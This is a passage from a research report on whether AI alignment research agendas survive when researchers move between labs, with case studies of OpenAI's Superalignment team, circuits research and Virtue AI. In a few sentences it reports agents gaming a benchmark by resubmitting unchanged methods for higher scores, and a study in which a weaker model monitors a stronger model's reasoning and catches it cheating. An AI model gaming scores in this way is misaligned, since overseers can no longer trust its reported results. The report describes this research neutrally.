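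| Dutch accounting | Partners, alone or in groups | New and established firms | Donor's dissolution | No | Firms without such departures | Risk was highest when a group founded a local firm |
| Silicon Valley law | Founders of three ranks | New firms | Survival of both firms | Partly, through staffing and practice areas | New firms with no traced donor | New firms survived longer; donors failed more often |
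| Danish labour market | Workers in all occupations | All kinds | Wages | No | People who moved alone | Joint movers earned 5.5% more |
| Professional basketball | Players, alone or in groups | Established teams | Playing statistics | No | Players who moved alone | Performance fell less in groups |
| Radio assembly | Nobody; groups stayed together or formed anew | Laboratory | Recall and quality | Yes | Strangers who had trained individually | Intact groups did better |
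| Paper boats | One group member | Existing groups | Adoption of a method | Yes | Newcomers with a worse method or no shared identity | Groups often adopted a better method |
| American football | Coaches | Established teams | Spread of a system and the donor's advantage | Yes | The donor in earlier years | The system spread and the donor's advantage eroded |
| Inventors | Nobody; a co-inventor died | Usually the same employer | Earnings and patents | No | Inventors whose co-inventor lived | Losses lasted, and were larger after long collaborations |
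| Acquired start-ups | Whole staffs | Larger companies | Departures | No | Ordinary hires | 34% left in the first year, against 12% |

Researchers observed the routine itself mainly in laboratories, where nobody's career was at stake, and in football, where coaches moved but most players stayed. Nobody followed an intact team of professionals from one employer to another and recorded how it worked before and after. Outside the laboratory, studies mostly measured how well people or firms performed. The law firm study comes closest to showing whether people kept doing the same work, because it compared the areas of law that the old and new firms practised.

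### Whether a routine needs a team

The claim that tacit routines move with teams but not with individuals is partly right. People who moved with colleagues did better than those who moved alone among Wall Street's star analysts, across the Danish labour market and in basketball. Because these settings have so little in common, the advantage is probably fairly general. One exception is the staff of acquired start-ups, who left faster than ordinary hires even though they had arrived together.

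The claim that routines cause the advantage is an inference. The radio experiment and the study of inventors support it best, because clients could not have caused either result. But both show that knowing particular people is valuable, not that a routine survives a move. A team can use its members' familiarity with one another to learn the host's routines, as basketball players do with a new coach's plays.

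Individuals can sometimes carry routines, contrary to the other half of the claim. One person brought a better folding method to a group that had never used it, and a few coaches re-created an elaborate passing system with new players.

The sizes of founding teams at Silicon Valley law firms also count against the idea that a routine needs a large group to carry it. If it did, new firms with more founders should have had an advantage. In Phillips's data, firms founded by former name partners had the smallest teams, averaging 2.85 people, and the lowest failure rate. Firms founded by former associates averaged 3.77 people and failed more often. Firms whose founders came from several donor firms had the largest teams, averaging 4.63 people, and seemed to do worse than those with a single donor. However, Phillips cites earlier research suggesting that high-ranking people are more likely to take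 junior staff with them, so a name partner's firm may have relied on familiar people in addition to its founders.

One person is more likely to be enough to transfer a routine when they understand all of it and have the authority to introduce it, as the coaches did. Moving as a team should help most with routines that people follow but cannot explain, as in the card game.

### How selection could produce a team advantage

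Talented people tend to work with one another, so teams could look good even if moving together didn't help them. Freund (2024) theorizes in *Superstar Teams* that when workers specialize, talented ones gain more from talented colleagues than other workers would, which gives them a reason to seek one another out. The difficulty of finding the right job keeps this sorting imperfect. A host that hires a whole team may therefore get better people than if it hired the same number of strangers, and those people would probably have done well on their own.

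Suppose that 200 researchers change labs, half of them strong and half ordinary, and that moving together has no effect at all. Two years later, 80% of the strong researchers and 40% of the ordinary ones are working as well as before, however they moved. Labs make team offers mainly to groups with good reputations, so 75 of the 100 people who move in teams are strong, compared with 25 of the 100 who move alone. The success rates are then

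teams: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

alone: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

A study would find a 20-point advantage for teams, all of it due to selection.

Controlling for past performance helps less than one might expect. Suppose that publication records misclassify one in five strong researchers and one in five weak ones. Among the team movers, 65 have strong records, and 60 of those are strong researchers. Among the solo movers, 35 have strong records, but only 20 of those are strong researchers. About 77% of team movers with strong records succeed, compared with 63% of solo movers with strong records, so 14 points of the 20-point gap remain. The gap is the same size among people with weak records.

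Selection of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the advantage also appeared when the Danish researchers compared different moves by the same worker and when the radio experimenters decided who trained together. Moving together probably helps, but less than a simple comparison of team and solo movers suggests.

Different people also choose different kinds of host. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007), in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?*, found that star analysts were more likely than other analysts to start firms, but less likely to move to existing ones. Firms founded by stars also survived more often. If alignment researchers behave similarly, a new lab might keep pursuing its founders' agenda because the founders are unusually good, whether or not being new also helped.

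Agenda survival may reflect another selection effect, because people leave for different reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top AI researchers care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach, as well as money. Five people who resign together because their lab cut their project evidently care about it, while someone who leaves alone for a better offer may be tired of theirs. The five would be more likely to continue the agenda even if they had no shared routine worth keeping.

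### How a good host can end an agenda

A team's output should hold up if it moves to an established lab with good engineers and plenty of computing power, as star analysts' performance did at stronger banks. Founders of a new organization have less support but are freer to copy their old routines, as the Silicon Valley lawyers seem to have done.

The help that protects a team's output can also draw the team away from its agenda. Suppose a team studies whether models' answers change when it alters their written reasoning. It joins a lab that has an excellent tool for examining a model's internal computations and six people to maintain it. A project that uses the tool takes three months, while rebuilding the team's old experimental set-up would take nine. Each time the team plans a project, using the tool looks sensible because it is quicker. After two years, the team could have finished eight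 projects without using its old method, even though nobody had decided to abandon the agenda.

The lab could prevent this by giving the team its own unit and budget, as Digital did for Robert Taylor's researchers, or by putting the team's leader in charge of the larger group. Either arrangement lasts only as long as the lab's managers support it. A new organization has other risks, because it must raise money and may need a product before the research is finished.

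This trade-off between output and agenda is a hypothesis. Studies of analysts measured output, and studies of new firms measured survival and resemblance to the donor. Nobody has measured both output and agenda for similar teams at the two kinds of host.

### Seven predictions

In the table, high confidence means several kinds of evidence agree. Moderate confidence means the evidence is sound but comes from a different kind of work, and low confidence means the prediction rests on one small study or an analogy.

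| Prediction | Main source | Confidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team that moves intact keeps its agenda more often than similar people who move singly | Radio groups, inventors' deaths and basketball | Moderate | Matched solo movers keep their agendas equally often |
| A team that moves in part works badly at first if its members keep their old roles | Experiments on groups that mix old and new members | Moderate | Partial teams that keep their old roles do as well as those that reassign them |
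| An established host protects output better, while a new host protects the agenda better | Star analysts for output; Phillips and the Dutch accountants for the agenda | Moderate for output, low for the agenda | Teams absorbed into established groups keep their agendas as often as teams that found labs |
| A group assembled from several labs is less stable than one from a single lab | Phillips, from 19 law firms | Low | Mixed groups of similar size and experience last as long |
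| People who did not choose the host leave mostly in the first year, and people who chose it leave more slowly | Kim's study of acquired start-ups | Moderate for the first part, low for the second | Voluntary teams lose as many people in the first year as acquired ones |
| Published techniques spread without the team, while unwritten judgement moves mainly with people | Citations after scientists moved; the card game and paper boats | High for techniques, moderate for judgement | Strangers who have only the papers choose the same follow-up experiments as the original group |
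| A donor usually absorbs the loss of one person, but loses the agenda if most of the team leaves | Banks that lost stars; scientific fields that lost a leader | Moderate | The remaining staff continue the same questions and methods after most of the team has gone |

The prediction about intact teams gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The studies measured rankings, pay, patents and playing statistics, and there is no sound way to convert these into a percentage of research agendas that survive a move.

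Confidence about techniques is high partly because AI systems have become good at repeating published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure fifteen months later. A host that wants a technique may therefore need only the paper and its code. But rerunning an experiment is much easier than deciding which one to run next, and papers often omit failed attempts.

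Recent moves between AI labs show that people who join voluntarily can still leave soon. Axios reports that several researchers whom Meta recruited at great expense left quickly, and that four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab left within a year, although these people had chosen their employer or helped create it. The market for AI researchers may give everyone too many reasons to leave. If so, voluntary teams could lose more people than teams in accounting or law, but still fewer than acquired teams.

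The harm to a donor may depend on which people leave as much as on how many. Phillips found that small and average-sized law firms became more likely to fail as a larger share of their name partners left for any reason, while in large firms these departures slightly reduced the risk. By contrast, firms with many associates suffered severely when regular partners left. Phillips infers that partners who supervise many associates are hard to replace. A large AI lab might similarly cope with losing the well-known head of its alignment group but struggle without the less famous researchers who supervise everyone's experiments.

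### A team of eight loses five

A hypothetical alignment team of eight studies written reasoning at a large lab. It has a leader, two senior researchers, three engineers and two junior researchers. The leader, one senior researcher, one engineer and both junior researchers leave together. The three who stay are the senior researcher who decides whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, and the two engineers who maintain the code for altering a model's reasoning.

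Most of the people have moved, but most of the working relationships have not. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Group | People | Pairs who still work together |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 8 | 28 |
| Those who leave | 5 | 10 |
| Those who stay | 3 | 3 |

The host gets 63% of the people and 36% of the pairs, and another 15 pairs are split between the two organizations. These figures are only a rough guide because some pairs matter far more than others. The split between the leader and the senior researcher who stayed could do more damage than most of the other 14 splits combined.

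More pairs will break up later. If the five leave independently at the two-year rate of the ordinary hires in Kim's study, each has a 65% chance of staying, and the expected number of pairs left after two years is 10 × 0.65² ≈ 4. The team would then have kept about one in seven of its original working relationships, even though it looked mostly intact on the day it moved.

Suppose first that the five join an established lab with an alignment group of 30. The lab gives them computing time in the first month and assigns them an experienced engineer. Like the mixed groups in the laboratory studies, the movers may keep their old division of work and give her the missing engineers' job, although she is much better at designing experiments. Nobody in the new group is as good at spotting odd results as the absent researcher, so the movers may start to rely on the host lab's rules for what counts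 as a finding.

The team's output should recover fairly quickly, perhaps within the first year, but its research agenda is at greater risk. Unless the leader controls the team's computing budget and decides what its members work on, their research questions will probably drift towards those of the 30 people around them. If that happens, the host lab may still consider the hire a complete success.

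Suppose the same five start a new lab. They spend much of the first year on tools, money and access to models, so they publish less. They also recruit three people from three other labs, who disagree about who may approve an experiment. At their old lab, nobody trusted a result until someone had repeated it on three large models. The founders keep this rule without much discussion, and it now uses a third of their computing budget. They are still more likely to be studying written reasoning two years later, provided their money and access to models last.

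The donor keeps the code, the computing time and three experienced people, and might hire five replacements within months. It can keep running the published experiments. But the replacements would outnumber the people who remember why the team chose those experiments, so its research questions could well change, much as they did at Xerox PARC after Taylor's group left. If only the leader had gone, 21 of the 28 pairs of colleagues would have remained, and the donor would have had a much better chance of continuing the team's research.

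A single real case that contradicted these predictions would be weak evidence against them, because the established lab might happen to have a manager who loves the team's question, or the new lab might run out of money for reasons unrelated to its routines. If ten similar teams went to each kind of host and their agendas survived equally often at both, that would be strong evidence against the prediction about hosts.

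### Where the analogy weakens

Alignment teams have no equivalent of the *Institutional Investor* ranking and no fee-paying clients who might follow them. The lack of clients reduces the advantage of moving together and also makes it easier for the new lab to redirect the team's agenda. An analyst's clients expect research on the same companies after a move and can take their business elsewhere if they don't get it. An alignment team may have nobody outside the new lab who both cares about its old questions and has the power to insist on them.

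Much alignment research is public, unlike a law firm's client files or a semiconductor company's manufacturing recipes. A researcher who moves alone can bring more of a technique to a new lab when colleagues there have already read the papers, and the old lab can continue more of the work after people leave. Both effects reduce the advantage of hiring a whole team, but they are much weaker for research that depends on unpublished results, which the movers may not be allowed to discuss.

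Access to frontier models, the most capable that labs have built, is a more serious difficulty. Lawyers can open an office with little equipment, but a new AI lab may have no frontier model to study. Phillips warns that founders' old routines should matter less where technology largely determines how a new organization works. Researchers whose agenda requires changing how a frontier model is trained may have to work at an established lab, even if that lab's routines threaten the agenda. The prediction that new organizations protect agendas should therefore apply mainly to work that researchers can do on smaller models, models with public weights, or models that another lab lets them use.

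AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which has no parallel in the older studies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so the share in alignment could be quite different, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

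If a team's AI agents run many of its experiments, the team leaves some of its working capacity behind when it changes labs. Suppose each of the eight researchers directs several agents built on the donor's unreleased model. The five who leave lose their agents, along with the instructions and tools that made them useful, and have to learn what the host's agents do well. More of the routine therefore belongs to the organization than we would estimate by counting only people.

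AI agents could also make a routine easier to move. They need explicit instructions, so a team that uses them may have to write down things it once left unsaid, such as when to repeat a surprising experiment. One researcher who remembers how to write such instructions might then re-create at a new lab a routine that used to take five people. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger, and the answer may depend on how much each lab's agents rely on internal tools.

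The prediction that unwritten judgement moves mainly with people could also become outdated. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If models keep improving at this, a host might get reasonable judgement about experiments without hiring anyone from the donor, though not necessarily the same judgement as the donor's team.

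Faster research also makes the two-year test of agenda survival harder to interpret. Dutch accountants could expect to audit much the same kinds of accounts two years after a move. With AI doing more of the work, an alignment team might answer its main question within a year of moving and sensibly turn to another. The test would therefore have to distinguish agendas that the team finished from those that did not survive the move.

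## Alignment research that has moved between AI labs

No AI lab is publicly known to have hired a whole alignment team from another lab. The closest large example is the research programme of OpenAI's Superalignment team, several of whose members left separately in 2024 and joined Anthropic. Both labs published their aims and much of their work, so outsiders can follow the programme in unusual detail.

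### What the Superalignment team set out to do

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It gave them four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on a very large scale. Training such a system safely would require scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for people to judge alone. The team also needed to understand generalization, or how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.

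Part of this agenda was older than the team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one, and that training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of the previous team's three pillars.

The team's best-known experiment came in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how well a strong AI model can learn from a supervisor that knows less than it does. Nobody can yet test this with people and a superhuman AI, so they used a small language model as the supervisor and a large one as the student. The small model labelled a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling.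 They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 70%, the PGR is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the researchers also trained it to make confident predictions. It did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people prefer.

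This experiment makes the agenda easier to trace than most. Many labs want to supervise AI systems smarter than people, but few would come up with the same set-up and measure independently.

### Who went to Anthropic

Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. He announced that his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research" (Fortune, 2024). Its stated aims were therefore nearly the same as those of his previous team.

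Most of his old colleagues did not come with him. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* describes departures that had begun the previous November. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, said that by August about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable future AI remained at OpenAI. He said the exits were not coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up".

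The weak-to-strong paper had 12 authors, and at least four later worked at Anthropic: Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Pavel Izmailov. These four are a third of the group, but they make up only six of its 66 possible pairs, so Anthropic got just 9% of the working relationships. Izmailov also changed subject, at least in part. ICLR's *Keynote 6* (2025), a conference biography, mentions Izmailov's contribution to a Claude model for reasoning and coding. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence, while Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar were still publishing from OpenAI in 2025.

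This was much closer to a leader's move followed by several individual ones than to a group exit, so it is a poor test of what an intact team can take to a new lab. A researcher who had only staff lists taken two years apart, like those of the Dutch accountants, would probably record it as a group exit.

Leike did arrive at Anthropic with authority, like the football coaches who could install a system with new players. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a mentor biography from a research training programme, describes him as co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

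### What they published there

A researcher's last paper at an old employer and first paper at a new one can both be poor guides to their current work, and later papers are more informative. For example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper on scalable oversight that Leike co-authored, came out in June 2024, after he had left.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, studied how to train a model on tasks that people cannot supervise reliably. Burns and Leike were among the 15 authors. The researchers had the strong model label the examples itself instead of giving it a weak supervisor. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it rules out contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness,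 training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The method failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way to infer this preference.

The method had changed, though the research question was the same. The change may have come as much from Burns personally as from the Superalignment team, because in 2022, while at Berkeley, Burns had published an unsupervised method for finding what a model knows.

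In 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, continued the 2023 work much more closely by giving the same problem to AI agents. Nine agents based on Claude proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their score was PGR, and the baselines included the method from the 2023 paper. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a test of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The project combined two of the aims Leike had announced. One of the baselines came from the third aim and has the strong model write critiques to help its weak supervisor.

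*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the automation to ten failures such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The paper cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement in its first sentence, but Leike is not an author. Chen was an Anthropic Fellow, Wen was at Berkeley and Kirchner worked at Anthropic. Kirchner is the only direct link to the OpenAI team, and nothing in the paper identifies it as the work of Leike's group.

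| Research associated with Anthropic | Published | Authors | Also authors of the 2023 OpenAI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on its own labels | June 2025 | 15 | Burns, Leike |
| An agent that repairs safety failures | March 2026 | 3 | None |
| Agents that study weak-to-strong training | 2026 | 5 | Kirchner, Leike |
| Agents that reduce ten alignment failures | August 2026 | 3 | Kirchner |

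The agenda passes the two-year test, since people at Anthropic were still working on the same problem with the same measure in 2026, but that doesn't show the research succeeded. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on a Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The August paper continues the 2023 team's work less closely than its subject suggests. That team worried most about tasks on which people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen and colleagues pursued the goal of an automated alignment researcher on the problems where success is easiest to check. They deliberately chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and contrasted these with scalable oversight, where success is hard to judge.

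Both agent studies also bear on the prediction that unwritten judgement moves between labs mainly when people do. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better starting from an experienced researcher's idea than choosing their own direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents did better when each started from a different assigned direction. Both findings can hold if variety helps but the quality of the first idea matters little because agents can try so many others. A host may therefore have less need to hire people who know what to try next, at least where a benchmark can score the result.

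Choosing the benchmark and deciding whether to believe the score still required judgement. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to resubmit an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A team's unwritten standards of evidence may become more valuable when agents produce results faster than people can inspect them.

### Would Anthropic have done this anyway?

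Anthropic had similar interests before Leike arrived. Its researchers published experiments on scalable oversight in 2022. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published 14 months before he joined, listed scaling supervision and understanding how AI systems generalize as research directions. Anthropic's later work on scalable oversight is therefore almost no evidence that Leike brought an agenda with him.

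Automated alignment research is only slightly better evidence. Once AI agents could run experiments, any lab with an alignment team had a reason to try it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton, none of whom had worked on the OpenAI paper, built an agent that repairs safety failures (*A3*, 2026). Joe Benton then helped write the weak-to-strong study with Leike and Kirchner. By 2026, people with no connection to the old team were evidently pursuing this part of the agenda, however it began at Anthropic.

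The weak-to-strong problem is the most distinctive of the three aims, and the people who moved probably did make a difference here. Leike named it as an aim when he arrived, and two people who wrote the 2023 paper worked on the automated version. But Burns and colleagues had released their code, and the measure takes one line to define. A competent group with no ties to them could have used both, just as the agents took a probing technique from Burns's 2022 paper and built it into a method that scored 0.93. So the most we can reasonably credit to the people who moved is the decision to keep working on this problem when Anthropic had many others to choose from.

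OpenAI kept working on part of the question after it dissolved the Superalignment team, and with it the 20% promise. According to Kokotajlo, some who stayed could continue similar projects on other teams. In 2025, Baker, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in which a weaker model read a stronger model's written reasoning and caught it cheating. This is also a weaker model supervising a stronger one, although the method is different from the Superalignment team's.

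### Two people who arrived alone

Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a cleaner example of a solo move. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, founded its Model Policy research team, and led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. At Anthropic, Vallone works under Leike.

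If solo movers tend to lose their agendas, by early 2028 Vallone should be working mainly on subjects that Anthropic's alignment team was already studying before the move. A staffed group at Anthropic that studied distressed users with methods like the OpenAI team's would count against this prediction. That evidence would be ambiguous, however, because Anthropic's *Alignment* page includes Claude's persona in the team's work, and how a chatbot treats distressed users depends partly on its persona. Lawsuits and Senate hearings have also given every large lab a reason to study the subject.

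John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment, according to Fortune (2024). He left about six months later, before anyone could tell whether the move had helped his alignment work, and joined Thinking Machines Lab.

### Circuits research from OpenAI to Anthropic

Researchers who study circuits try to work out, step by step, how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. The approach became widely known through *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), which Chris Olah and five colleagues wrote at OpenAI. They studied what made individual neurons respond in a network that recognizes images. For example, they read the connection strengths of a neuron that detected cars and found that it combined earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responded most when the windows were at the top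 and the wheels at the bottom.

Olah helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Quartz reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei started the company with nine other former OpenAI staff. According to the predictions, a group that leaves together for a new organization is more likely to keep its research agenda. But this group was not the circuits team. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic's researchers published in December 2021, has 25 authors, and only Olah had also co-written *Zoom In*.

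Many of the other authors knew one another from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had all worked on its 2020 study of how language models improve with size. They would have known a lot about training language models, which Olah's group had not been studying. The team that moved was therefore made up largely of people who already knew one another, and one of them brought a research agenda that most of the others had not worked on.

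The researchers adapted their method to language models. The 2021 paper analyzed very small ones and concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information between words. It described pairs of heads that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. The researchers were still reading an algorithm from a network's connections, as they had with the car detector, so the agenda passes the test at the two-year mark in early 2023.

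Anthropic's researchers then made a larger change in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where they stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of analysis. *Zoom In* had already described neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had explained how a network might store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a related technique to trace how such features combine inside a version of Claude.

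| Paper | Lab | Authors who also wrote *Zoom In* |
|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) | Anthropic | Olah |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Anthropic | Olah |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) | Anthropic | Olah, Carter |
| *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) | OpenAI | Cammarata, Goh |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) | Anthropic | Olah, Carter |

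Shan Carter first appears as an author at Anthropic in 2023, when the work was already well established. The overlap in authors is therefore too small for an intact circuits team to have brought the agenda to Anthropic. A leader with a clear programme, a set of published papers and a host lab he had helped to found seem to have been enough. Neel Nanda, one of the main authors of the 2021 paper, later led similar research at Google DeepMind, which again suggests that one well-placed person can start such work somewhere new.

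OpenAI also kept part of the agenda. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had both co-written *Zoom In*, worked on the 2023 paper in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of another model's neurons. In 2025, OpenAI published research on circuits in networks trained to have few connections, and no one who had co-written *Zoom In* was an author. This fits the prediction that a donor can absorb the loss of one person, even a leader.

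### Why two survivals prove little

Both agendas survived, and neither needed an intact team. But two cases are too few to show that moving together has little value, because they are compatible with a wide range of survival rates. Even if only 22% of agendas survived a move, two out of two would survive about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

Selection bias is a worse problem. People remember circuits research and the superalignment programme because someone kept publishing on them. A researcher who moved in 2022, found no colleagues interested in the old question and switched to another would leave little record. A list of well-known moves therefore overrepresents research that survived, and nobody knows how many failures it omits. Choosing cases before their outcomes are known would avoid this bias.

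### Virtue AI's founders at Meta

In June 2026, Meta's AI division hired three founders of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, along with other members of its team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* describes the start-up's products as automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), guardrails that operate while a model is running, and governance tools. The article presents the deal as hiring a discrete team instead of a whole company, which makes it a lift-out, although the terms and the number of staff who moved are not public.

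The three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, had worked together before starting the company. They helped write *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested GPT models for eight kinds of weakness, including leaks of private information and vulnerability to misleading prompts. If years of joint work help a group keep its agenda, this one should have an advantage.

Meta split the three Virtue AI founders it hired between two managers when they arrived. Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the AI division, while Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who runs Meta's fundamental research lab. They may still collaborate, but the split gives them separate priorities and possibly separate budgets. Axios does not name Virtue AI's fourth founder, Carlos Guestrin, among the hires.

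The predictions suggest that the group will maintain its output better than its agenda. Meta has engineers, computing power and an urgent use for the work, since the internal memo that Axios saw links the hires to increasingly capable agents. Virtue AI sold its tools to other businesses, which presumably wanted protection for many models. At Meta, the group could become very productive at protecting Meta's own agents but stop building tests that apply to any company's agents.

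Three signs by June 2028 would suggest that the agenda had survived: Li, Song and Koyejo still publish together, former Virtue AI staff are among their co-authors, and they still test models from several companies across many kinds of risk. If the founders publish separately and only on Meta's products, the agenda has probably ended, even if all of them remain at Meta. Continued work on AI security would not show that it had survived, because Meta already did such work. In 2023 it released Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts and replies for harmful content.

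An earlier check is possible in June 2027. Most acquired staff who leave do so in their first year, but these founders presumably negotiated their own move and should be more likely to stay. The junior staff may have had less choice. If they leave quickly while the founders stay, the group would keep its best-known members but lose many of the people who ran its tests. Public author lists and professional profiles would probably show these departures, but outsiders would learn very little if the company kept people and stopped them from publishing.

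### Other groups, and teams that stayed

Researchers who work on making models more capable have also moved in groups. In January 2026, OpenAI hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). OpenAI said the hires had been in preparation for several weeks, while Thinking Machines said it had parted ways with Zoph. Zoph had worked at OpenAI before and so knew the company unusually well, but by June he was leaving again, according to Axios, which gave no reason. His departure separated him from both Metz and Schoenholz within about five months of the move.

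The move also shows that a new lab may protect its founders' way of working while they stay and then lose them to an established lab. The studies of law and accounting firms do not capture this danger well. Fortune (2026) points out that young AI labs can offer their founding teams valuable shares but struggle to match the cash that larger rivals pay.

Safety researchers have left AI labs together more often than they have joined new ones together. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three answered the allegations against them in a joint letter, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). They do not appear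 to have announced by early December that they would join the same organization. If they do join the same lab, they would be a small group that did not choose when to leave, which would reduce one kind of selection effect.

Agendas can also end without anyone changing employer. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI did so in early 2026 and moved the seven members to other teams. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The research on Wall Street compared stars who moved with stars who stayed, because those who stay decline too. Research on alignment teams needs the same comparison. If half of all agendas end within two years at labs where nobody leaves, and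 half also end within two years when teams move, then moving has not made agendas more likely to end.
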